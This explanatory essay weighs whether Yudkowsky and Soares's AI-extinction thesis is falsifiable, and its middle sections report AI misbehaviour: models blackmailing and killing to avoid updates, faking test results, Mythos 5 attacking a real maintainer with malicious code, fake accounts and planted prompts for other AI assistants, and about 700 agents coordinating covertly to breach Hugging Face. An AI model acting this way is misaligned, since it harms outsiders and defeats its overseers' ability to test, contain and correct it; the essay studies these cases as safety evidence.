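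The wording of the thesis favors Yudkowsky and Soares if the tool was a real breakthrough, and the critic if the company merely ran the sparse autoencoders of 2025 on a bigger computer. Most progress will probably fall somewhere between, and after a good outcome each side will be tempted to choose the description that suits it. After a disaster that left survivors, proponents would instead want to say that nothing important had changed, and critics would want to say that the machine was a new kind of system.

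The two sides should therefore settle the description before anyone knows the outcome. They could again use the builders' written predictions as the test, but with a stricter requirement borrowed from ARC's problem that the builders work from the network's internals, without running it. If the predictions were good, the machine would fall outside the thesis, and neither side could later use it as evidence. If they were bad, a safe superintelligence would count as a refutation.

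The two sides would have to agree on whether Scientist AI counts as a current technique. Barrett and colleagues treat it as an alternative training technique, but it is still a neural network that learns by gradient descent, and its makers would not be able to read everything it had learned. If Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a current technique, its success would refute their thesis; otherwise, they can't use the thesis to argue that Scientist AI would be deadly.

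### What this means for a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues observe that the argument in their book assumes developers keep using current training practices, which leaves other techniques that might produce safer AI, such as Bengio's, "out of frame". The draft treaty is not limited to those practices, and forbids its parties to develop superintelligence "by any means".

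So the ban is broader than the thesis that supports it. Someone could be certain that a superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone and still see no reason in that to forbid one built by a method its makers understood. Barrett and colleagues say the decision also requires that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments need to enact it now. They think the book argues for these two claims far less fully.

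The mismatch weakens the argument less than it first seems to. A safe method doesn't protect anyone from a rival who uses a dangerous one, so the existence of Scientist AI would be no reason to let other companies carry on as before. It might strengthen the case for stopping them, because the world would give up less by doing so. The reasons behind the thesis also apply to any mind that people grow without understanding it, which may include Scientist AI. The treaty justifies restricting work that leads toward superintelligence by citing uncertainty about when further progress would produce it. Inspectors who can't tell how close a project is to superintelligence may also be unable to judge its safety.

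Barrett and colleagues also point out that countries could withdraw from a treaty and resume development, whereas extinction is permanent. That favors a halt while the alternatives remain unproven, as all of them did in late 2026. It doesn't favor a permanent ban on every method, because a country gives up medical, scientific and economic benefits for as long as it halts development. The book's argument best supports a ban on superintelligence built with current techniques, and a procedure for developers of a different method to try to show that the argument doesn't apply to it.

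## Whether evidence from today's models reaches claims about superintelligence

Experiments on existing models can strengthen or weaken the reasons for Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, to the extent that those models resemble the machine the thesis is about, but they can't refute the thesis itself. Both sides cite such experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that no number of good results from weaker models will ever be enough.

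### Before and after

The book's argument divides AI development at a "gap", the point where a system becomes able to overpower humanity. Before the gap, an AI can neither kill everyone nor stop engineers from changing its goals, so engineers can correct their mistakes. After it, the AI must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

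The argument also holds that an AI that would seize power if it could has good reason to behave well while it can't. No test run while an attempt would fail can settle how the AI will act once it could succeed, which is what developers most need to know.

The dividing line here is power, but the thesis's condition is about intelligence, and an AI could be able to overpower humanity without exceeding every human at almost every mental task. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending the book, points out that the AI in the book's takeover story becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. The real test might therefore come earlier than the thesis's wording suggests.

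The same essay says that the "It" in the book's title is "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world", which narrows the thesis considerably. The book's central sentence refers only to "an artificial superintelligence", so a harmless one built with current techniques and understanding would refute it. If "it" has to be misaligned, a harmless superintelligence falls outside the claim, and the thesis no longer covers how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one.

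### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

Barnett and colleagues, of the AI company Mechanize, see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that can't take over the world and AIs that can. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world, and that AIs will pass through the same middle range. If people used genetic engineering to make their descendants smarter, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but society would have had many generations to notice problems. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI's models likewise became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept patching them, without discovering any general solution to alignment.

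Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, argues that the claim of a single try depends on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is continuous, even at a fast pace, people will get more than one try.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Humanity has plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft but would still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, people would learn something from a weak AI's failed takeover attempt, but they would not gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

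Whether gradual progress gives warning depends largely on how patient a hostile AI would be. Suppose five successive models would have a 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 percent chance of winning if they tried to take over. If they are hostile and impatient, the first one tries and fails 19 times out of 20, which warns everyone. If they are hostile but wait for odds of at least 80 percent, the first three look harmless, and the fourth tries and usually succeeds.

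The comparisons with enhanced humans and Microsoft make a middle range plausible, but they do not show that people would have long enough to learn from it or that the AIs in it would reveal their aims. Enhanced humans would take about twenty years to grow up, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Microsoft consists of people, most of whom would refuse to help exterminate humanity.

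### "Insufficient" rather than "irrelevant"

Collier takes Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that studying current AIs can teach us nothing about superintelligence. *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this reading and says they consider present work relevant but insufficient. By its account, they think gradual progress over a decade would help, but alignment is so hard that people would still fail.

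This reply makes the position more reasonable but also easier to challenge with evidence. If present work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, its results can matter. Each success should reduce the work that remains, and the position's defenders need some idea of how much remains.

The philosopher William MacAskill made this point in an exchange about the book, objecting in part that developers can test models in a wide variety of environments. The obvious reply is that developers can't safely test an AI in the environment that matters most, one in which it could actually take over. They can simulate that environment, but the test works only if the AI believes the simulation is real.

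MacAskill also asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do will be insufficient. That work includes research done with the help of AIs of roughly human ability, and whatever people achieve in the extra time gained by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them. MacAskill, who has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, favors many measures that each help somewhat.

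If four independent lines of work each had a 10 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, each line would need less than about a 1.3 percent chance. A defender of the book can answer that the four are not independent, because they all have to keep working through the same untestable step from before to after. That is a good reason to expect a total lower than 34 percent, but it does not establish that the total is below 5 percent.

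The asteroid comparison has a similar weakness. Astronomers who know an asteroid's mass and course can calculate how hard a spacecraft must push it, but nobody can yet calculate how much alignment research a superintelligence requires. Calling the research "insufficient" therefore relies on a judgment about that amount.

AIs could greatly increase the amount of research without settling whether it is the right kind. Suppose they learned to reduce every form of misbehavior that people could identify and score. Anyone who still predicted failure could not blame a shortage of researchers, but they could argue that the failure they fear might not appear until an AI is powerful, when measuring it would be too late.

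### Six cases of bad behavior

Yudkowsky and Soares do use evidence from today's models. They list six cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the book's online supplement. The right-hand column of the table gives a human counterpart for each.

| What happened | A human counterpart |
|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, blackmailed, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware | A blackmailer who covers their tracks |
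| In a hypothetical scenario, nine of ten models chose to kill a person to avoid an update | Someone who kills to save themselves |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its results on hard coding problems; one user reported that it apologized and then cheated again | A student who cheats on exams |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | An antisemite |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | A courtier |
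| Chatbots drove users toward delusion, psychosis and suicide | A cult leader |

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast two theories. On the "alien drives" theory, models have strange aims that usually happen to coincide with being helpful. The rival theory is that "it's easy to make AIs nice". Both predict good behavior in ordinary use, so only unusual cases can distinguish them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think these six clearly favor alien drives.

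Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviors are distinctly human, and observe that Hitler was a person. Collier offers an ordinary commercial explanation for flattery, which keeps users engaged and so makes the models more profitable. Anthropic also gives the blackmail a partly human explanation, mainly blaming training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). But a model could learn blackmail from human-written stories about evil machines without having anything like a human's motives.

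The supplement also contains better evidence of strangeness than its six cases. Conversations between language models sometimes turn into gibberish. GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models judged delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. These behaviors are less alarming than blackmail but much harder to match with a familiar human fault.

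A superintelligence with the motives of a human blackmailer might be as deadly as one with alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behavior is as rare among chatbots as among people, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor making humans smarter. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals. The argument is valid, but its premise about similar morals needs evidence from high-stakes situations, and millions of polite conversations provide little of that. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers some indirect support. Models train on so much human writing that they plausibly learn human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness early on, although a model can have a concept of honesty without being honest.

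### What each theory predicted beforehand

Blackmail by a model is about as likely under a "human drives" theory as under an "alien drives" theory, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Both predict it better than the theory that niceness is easy, if that theory means failures should almost never occur. But Barnett and colleagues don't hold that version, since they consider flattery and cheating on tests among the most plausible future risks.

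Neither side gets much credit for foresight, because Yudkowsky and Soares published their list after the six cases had happened, and Barnett and colleagues proposed human drives even later. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or predict that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky expected AI to go almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but it has spent years in between.

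Older experiments tested something closer to a prediction. Barrett and colleagues cite work on CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "reach the end", and moving the coin meant the two aims required different actions. The result supports the general worry about unintended aims, though Barrett and colleagues note that people dispute how far it extends to language models.

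Collier also points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed people would design AIs by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. If he was confident before any chatbot misbehaved, the six cases can't have been the main source of his confidence. Explaining them away would therefore leave most of his case intact, including the before-and-after argument, which doesn't depend on them.

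### The replays of an attack on a real person

Researchers had much stronger evidence about model behavior by late 2026. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

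In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described its targets as "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses. In separate runs, they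 asked the model directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Its arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. For example, it found a file of instructions for Claude in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

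They then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how general the problem was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
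| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same dispositions might have gone ahead. This is a small example of the before-and-after problem, since developers can infer little from behavior that depends on a model's weakness about how it would behave once that weakness is gone.

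Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better aligned or better at recognizing tests. Anthropic separately found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models, and offered some evidence that updated training caused the decline.

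The results give evidence both for and against MacAskill's proposal. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and the 100 scenarios showed that the July attack was not a fluke, so testing in more environments clearly helps. But in 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses it was getting as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replays because they couldn't trust the results. If models keep getting better at detecting simulations, the number of environments will matter less than whether any of them is convincing.

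The replays support a premise behind claims about superintelligence, that current training can produce a capable agent whose answers about right and wrong do not predict what it does. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The experiments provide no evidence of a wish to take over the world. They also cover only cybersecurity exercises and rely heavily on written reasoning that may not reflect what causes a model's behavior.

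### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Another incident in July 2026 involved many AIs. Some agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety organization, to OpenAI. They spent six days there, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

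Roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and together pursued goals that none could have reached alone. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

The incident bears most directly on the premise that people could contain a misaligned AI. Some people hope that many separate AIs would keep one another in check, but here hundreds of separate agents cooperated against their developer's intentions. These agents shared a task, however, which made cooperation easier. METR studied a single incident after the fact, so its report can't establish how often agents would behave this way. It also doesn't show what they would do with the power to defeat humanity, since they were apparently seeking information about a test.

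Both July incidents also give some support to Barnett and colleagues. The agents were impatient, people caught them, and developers could respond. Gradual progress should produce early failures like these if misaligned AIs don't wait for good odds. But the incidents are a selected sample, because an agent that was waiting would leave no incident to investigate.

### Four grades of access

Barrett and colleagues sort systems into four grades according to whether the system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it. These grades can describe how far evidence from today's models is from its target.

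| Grade | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exists and is directly testable | A simple pump | Measurements of the system itself |
| Exists but is too complex to test exhaustively | Mythos 5 | Tests of some situations, plus experience with similar systems |
| Does not exist yet but is of a known kind | The next version of a current model | Earlier versions, tests of components and established theory |
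| Unprecedented in kind | The superintelligence in the book | Analogy, historical comparisons and contested theory |

The pump and the two AI models are added examples, but Barrett and colleagues themselves put the book's superintelligence in the last grade. There can still be evidence about a more remote system, but more steps separate that evidence from the conclusion, and people can dispute each one. A replay of Mythos 5 shows fairly directly what Mythos 5 does in the replayed situation. Applying the result to its successor means assuming that the successor's training is similar, and applying it to a superintelligence means also assuming that much greater ability won't change how the AI acts on its aims.

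The continuum objection amounts to a claim that superintelligence belongs in the third grade, because it will be the next version of something familiar. Suppose ten generations separate today's models from a superintelligence, and a lesson from one generation has a 90 percent chance of still holding in the next. If the chances are independent, a lesson from today has about a 35 percent chance of holding through all ten generations. At 70 percent per generation, the chance is about 3 percent.

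But developers can study each generation as it arrives, so by the ninth they would need to extrapolate only one step. Barrett and colleagues recommend iterative development or gradual deployment, which can turn a system of a remote grade into one that people can partly test. Evidence about superintelligence can therefore be weak today and much better later. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this and still object to the last step, because that is when the AI gains the ability to win and people can no longer correct an error after they discover it. They call it a mistake to assume confidently that lessons from language models will transfer to superintelligence.

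### Whether good behavior must count too

If today's models are relevant enough that their blackmail supports the thesis, then their honesty should count against it. Collier thinks the book doesn't meet this standard and calls its thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because the book includes facts when they help and turns to pure reasoning when they don't. Passes and failures can be given different weight only if they differ in how likely they are, as the earlier example of a test with doubtful relevance showed.

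Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's good behavior as weaker evidence than its bad behavior. They say a chatbot's assurance that it is friendly means little because developers trained it "over and over and over until it said that sort of thing". In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, since many different aims could produce the same conduct. They find blackmail more informative because developers never set out to train a model to do it.

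Barnett and colleagues object that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Even if most conceivable reasons for sharing cookies are sinister, they argue, nobody should suspect poison without specific evidence. The comparison assumes that people know an AI as well as they know a coworker. A salesperson on commission is a closer match. Customers learn little about the salesperson's character from a friendly manner, though they would be foolish to conclude that the salesperson plans to murder them.

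Training a model to appear friendly is therefore a legitimate reason to discount its friendly talk. Another of the supplement's arguments would discount evidence of bad behavior as well. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* responds to evidence that good behaviors go together by distinguishing the "masks" a model wears from the machinery that chooses them, and argues that good conduct by one mask reveals little about the drives behind it. But Grok's "MechaHitler" persona was also a mask, so by the same reasoning it shows only that Grok's developers had trouble controlling which mask appeared.

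Critics can also be selective about evidence. Barnett and colleagues set aside the strange behavior that people provoke with specially designed prompts, because a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily face inputs chosen to trick it. They then argue against the book by pointing out that people rarely, if ever, catch chatbots plotting to kill everyone. But ordinary conversations give a chatbot no realistic chance of killing everyone, so a weak AI with terrible aims would usually look as harmless in them as one with good aims.

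Järviniemi and colleagues treat both kinds of doubt more evenly. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, so that the test exaggerates the danger, while a model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better and hide the danger. They looked for both beliefs in the models' written reasoning, so how much weight they give a result doesn't depend on whether it was welcome. They still recommend taking bad behavior seriously when a model calls its surroundings simulated, because Mythos 5 said a real person was simulated.

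AISI was similarly cautious about a good result. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. If researchers ruled out that explanation and got the same result in situations unlike the models' training, anyone who cites the July attack as evidence of bad aims would have to count the result as evidence of better aims. A proponent could still say that the result is not evidence about an AI strong enough to win, but would then have to say the same about the July attack.

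## The dispute over whether the claims are unfalsifiable

If we can learn nothing from today's models about an AI strong enough to defeat humanity, critics can fairly ask what could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis before it is too late. Many of them call the thesis unfalsifiable because they think nothing could. This charge combines complaints about the thesis, the theory behind it and the people who defend it, and some of these complaints are much stronger than others.

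### The charge

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) explained how it would try to persuade governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied in a comment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several people at MIRI seem to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world pauses AI development. (Barnett put it below 20 percent.)
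2. A model of the world that supports such confidence should also yield novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe.
3. MIRI rarely makes such predictions, and Barnett knew of no major one that had come true in 20 years.
4. The record of past technologies suggests that the probability of doom is low to begin with.
5. People should therefore be skeptical of MIRI's theoretical arguments, especially when those arguments are vague.

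In their 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory with testable consequences for systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask the two to produce the superintelligence itself as proof. They also complain that whenever new evidence seems to challenge Yudkowsky and Soares, the two answer that their theory had always allowed for it. Whether the two are reinterpreting their old claims or the claims were always too vague to fail, Barnett and colleagues say, the theory only explains events afterward.

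The same essay says that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. But a theory that predicts this is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The complaints that the theory is unfalsifiable and that its prediction has failed can both be fair only if the prediction follows from the theory and its defenders refuse to accept it.

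A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog drew a similar prediction from the theory. If training produced catastrophic misalignment by default, he argued, AIs should already have seriously considered takeover in their written reasoning. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, denies that this follows. He argues that training doesn't reward thoughts of takeover, since they can't lead to success there, and he doubts that current models are strategic enough to invent the idea. He does expect models to try to gain power and avoid shutdown in small, local ways, and he expects the first real thoughts of takeover to sound benign, like a wish to reach more people to help them.

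At least one MIRI researcher makes predictions about systems too weak to take over the world. The first prediction is useful because models that became much more capable without ever seeking power would count against it. The second is much harder to test, since many innocent remarks by a helpful AI would fit it.

Even a striking event may not show which side is right. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained unauthorized access, which loosely fits Harms's expectation. But they were apparently seeking information about a test, which fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation that AIs will cheat on tests.

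### Predicting the end without the middle

Yudkowsky answers Barnett's second premise by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps leading to them. Barnett called this a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting.

An outcome can sometimes be predicted even when the details of how it comes about cannot. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it will survive an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion. MIRI's favorite example is the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win.

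Physicists trust the half-life because they have measured many other atoms of the same kind, and chess players have seen Stockfish win many games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Barnett also objected that the chess comparison assumes a two-sided contest and leaves open whether "winning" means killing everyone or merely controlling more resources.

Other participants pointed out that a sound prediction of an endpoint usually comes with some predictions about the path to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its color, but can say where it will appear in the sky before impact. Someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 normally also has a forecast for 2070.

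Barnett's second premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it raises a serious problem for people who are nearly certain. Confidence about an endpoint has to come from similar past cases or from a theory that has passed tests elsewhere. MIRI has no similar past cases, so it needs such a theory. It concedes part of the difficulty when it writes that the capabilities it fears most "can't really be shown in a demo", and that by the time they can be shown, it will be too late.

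### Falsifiability as a relation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI and holds views similar to MIRI's but milder, asked Barnett whether the same complaints applied to him. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Barnett's complaint thus depended on MIRI's behavior as well as its beliefs.

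Kokotajlo's main reply was that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He takes "X is unfalsifiable" to be short for "X and some rival Y make the same predictions", in which case Y is equally unfalsifiable. If both theories assign the same probability to each observation until it is too late, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the odds between them don't change. Someone who already thought doom unlikely can go on thinking so, but cannot cite the lack of tests as a further reason. Kokotajlo prefers to say that this long overlap in predictions is unfortunate for humanity but has no bearing on which theory is true.

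Defenders of this view compare the debate to three onlookers making predictions about a dog in a burning room. The first says the fire will grow and kill the dog, the second says it will go out, and the third says it will grow but somehow not kill the dog. As the room gets hotter, the second onlooker is proved wrong, but the other two predictions still fit what has happened. In the defenders' telling, most people first denied that human-level AI was coming. Later they accepted that it was, but denied that it would kill everyone and complained that the opposite view was untestable.

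This argument has some merit, but progress in AI doesn't favor the prediction that humanity will die out over the prediction that it will survive. Ray Kurzweil also predicted very powerful AI and was far more optimistic about it. MIRI deserves credit for taking such AI seriously early on, but that credit does not extend to its prediction of extinction.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence that the two sides mostly agree about the present. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs. The speakers differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer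 scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. However, two people can agree on a fact once they have seen it, even if only one of them predicted it.

### Randall's objection

Another participant, Martin Randall, denied that falsifiability is symmetric. Suppose one theory is that Jesus will come again and another is that he will not. His coming would falsify the second theory, but no fixed period without it would falsify the first, because he could still come later.

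Randall's other example compares a theory that the sky is green, a theory that it is not green, and a theory that it could be either. Looking at the sky could contradict the first or second theory but never the third. The example follows the standard definition, under which a hypothesis is falsifiable if a test could logically contradict it.

Kokotajlo replied that the believer in the Second Coming presumably gives it some small chance of happening tomorrow, so each uneventful day is slight evidence against the belief, and that evidence would add up over time. He also argued that the standard definition is too strict, because leading theories of cosmology allow a tiny probability of almost any experience, so nothing could logically contradict them. Randall answered that cosmologists make the background assumption that they are not in one of those improbable cases. This assumption works much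 like a scope condition.

A calculation shows that Kokotajlo and Randall are each partly right. Suppose the third, noncommittal theory implies a 50 percent chance that the sky is green, and the sky turns out to be blue. The theory that the sky is not green implied a 100 percent chance of a non-green sky, so the odds on the noncommittal theory against it fall by half. Kokotajlo is right that a theory can lose support without being contradicted. But these odds could not have fallen by more than half against any rival after one look at the sky, because no theory can imply a probability above 100 percent. The same observation rules out the theory that the sky is green, which supports Randall's point that theories can differ greatly in how much they risk.

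The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a critic predicts with 90 percent confidence that each new generation of chatbots will behave better than the last, while a proponent says that anything could happen and puts the chance at 50 percent. If five generations in a row do behave better, someone who began 90 percent confident in the proponent's theory should end up about 32 percent confident. The proponent could avoid this by also predicting, with 90 percent confidence, that chatbots will keep behaving better until one is strong enough to win. But then a chatbot that behaved worse would not be evidence for the proponent's theory, because both sides had given that outcome a 10 percent chance.

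Each uneventful day is evidence against the Second Coming, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, because nobody has yet met the thesis's conditions. Once somebody does, extinction would immediately prove the skeptics wrong, while survival would weaken the case for the thesis only gradually.

### Bets

Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is most useful for judging people. Good forecasters look for questions on which their predictions differ from other people's and offer to bet on them, while fortune-tellers avoid such questions. He rates MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI.

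Few bets are on record. In a discussion involving Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, one participant complained that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares had failed. The researcher Paul Christiano had little more success with Yudkowsky. They ended up betting only on the speed of progress, specifically on how long AI would take to meet a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The participant considered this a weak test and unrelated to the main dispute.

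Soares partly blames the critics for this dispute. In Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), he says he has offered since 2015 to state his predictions in advance to people who think events have proved him wrong, and that they have rarely accepted. He says he would have predicted, for instance, that GPT-3 could easily learn to give approved answers to simple ethical questions, because he never thought that was the hard part. This is a fair answer to critics who never asked for his predictions. But forecasters can publish predictions without being asked, and published predictions are much easier to check.

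### Whether missing evidence counts against a claim

Harms objects to critics who reject the thesis because the case for it is inconclusive. He thinks this is a problem with the evidence, not with the idea. He later imagined someone before the invention of telescopes proposing a wild idea supported only by a convoluted argument. A listener who gave the idea a 1 percent chance beforehand should still give it about 1 percent. The listener doubts the idea because it seemed unlikely to begin with, and the bad argument is no further reason to doubt it.

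Harms allows an exception for claims that predict strong evidence by now. If someone had argued that every AI as large as Claude would be an obvious sociopath, the lack of obvious sociopaths would count heavily against that argument.

One reader replied that a book by leading experts should contain the best evidence for its thesis, so an unconvincing book is evidence against the thesis. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a book is to contain strong evidence if the thesis is true. Suppose a reader initially thinks the thesis has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that the book has a 30 percent chance of containing strong evidence if the thesis is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. A weak book should then lower the reader's confidence in the thesis only to about 8 percent. If the 30 percent chance were 95 percent instead, the same weak book should lower it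 to about 0.6 percent.

Harms's argument answers a bad objection to the thesis, but he accepts that it isn't a reason to be nearly certain the thesis is true. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because one short book on a wild and controversial topic shouldn't make anyone extremely confident. He says the authors' own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none.

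A failed search for a solution is evidence that a problem is hard only if a successful search would have been evidence that it was easier. If Yudkowsky and Soares became more confident because they found no solution, then finding one should have made them less confident. An observation could therefore have counted against their view, which helps answer the charge that it is unfalsifiable. They may also have become more confident just by thinking, as mathematicians do. But outsiders cannot easily judge either process, and a long search will also fail if the searchers look in the wrong places.

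### Whether the scope moved

The charge that Yudkowsky and his colleagues explain things after the fact depends on what they said before language models existed. Collier recounts that the institute that became MIRI began in 2000 with the goal of building a superintelligence. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, records a guess Yudkowsky made in 2001 about the institute's "seed AI", a program that would understand its own code and rewrite it to become smarter. He expected it to take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

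In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to picture a single programming team with "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which MIRI published, introduced Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". Friendly AI meant AI with aims that are good for people.

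Soares and Bensinger agree that seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess, but say that the institute discussed self-improvement mainly to answer people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. They also defend the guess as reasonable in 2003, when no approach to AI, including deep learning, worked very well. It seemed then that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean program to do the rest. A commenter replied that seed AI was more than a debating point, because the institute had said on its website around 2006 that it intended to build one.

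Instead, researchers produced a great deal of intelligence without understanding it. Soares and Bensinger admit that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go, and write that "we lose Bayes points" for this, meaning credit as forecasters. In January 2015 Soares gave deep learning a 10 to 40 percent chance of going all the way to AGI. He and Yudkowsky changed their minds substantially after AlphaGo. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that most computer scientists did not anticipate deep learning's rapid success either. The error was common, but it is awkward for people who claim unusual insight into where AI is heading.

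MIRI's plans changed too. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, it gave up the plan to build a safe AI itself mainly because alignment turned out to be technically harder than it had hoped. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which Harms also wrote, reports that Yudkowsky used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that valued love and fun but not music or freedom. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close.

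| Subject | Earlier view | Later view | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A small, well-understood program that rewrites itself | Probably a large network that nobody understands | Deep learning worked, and understanding did not come |
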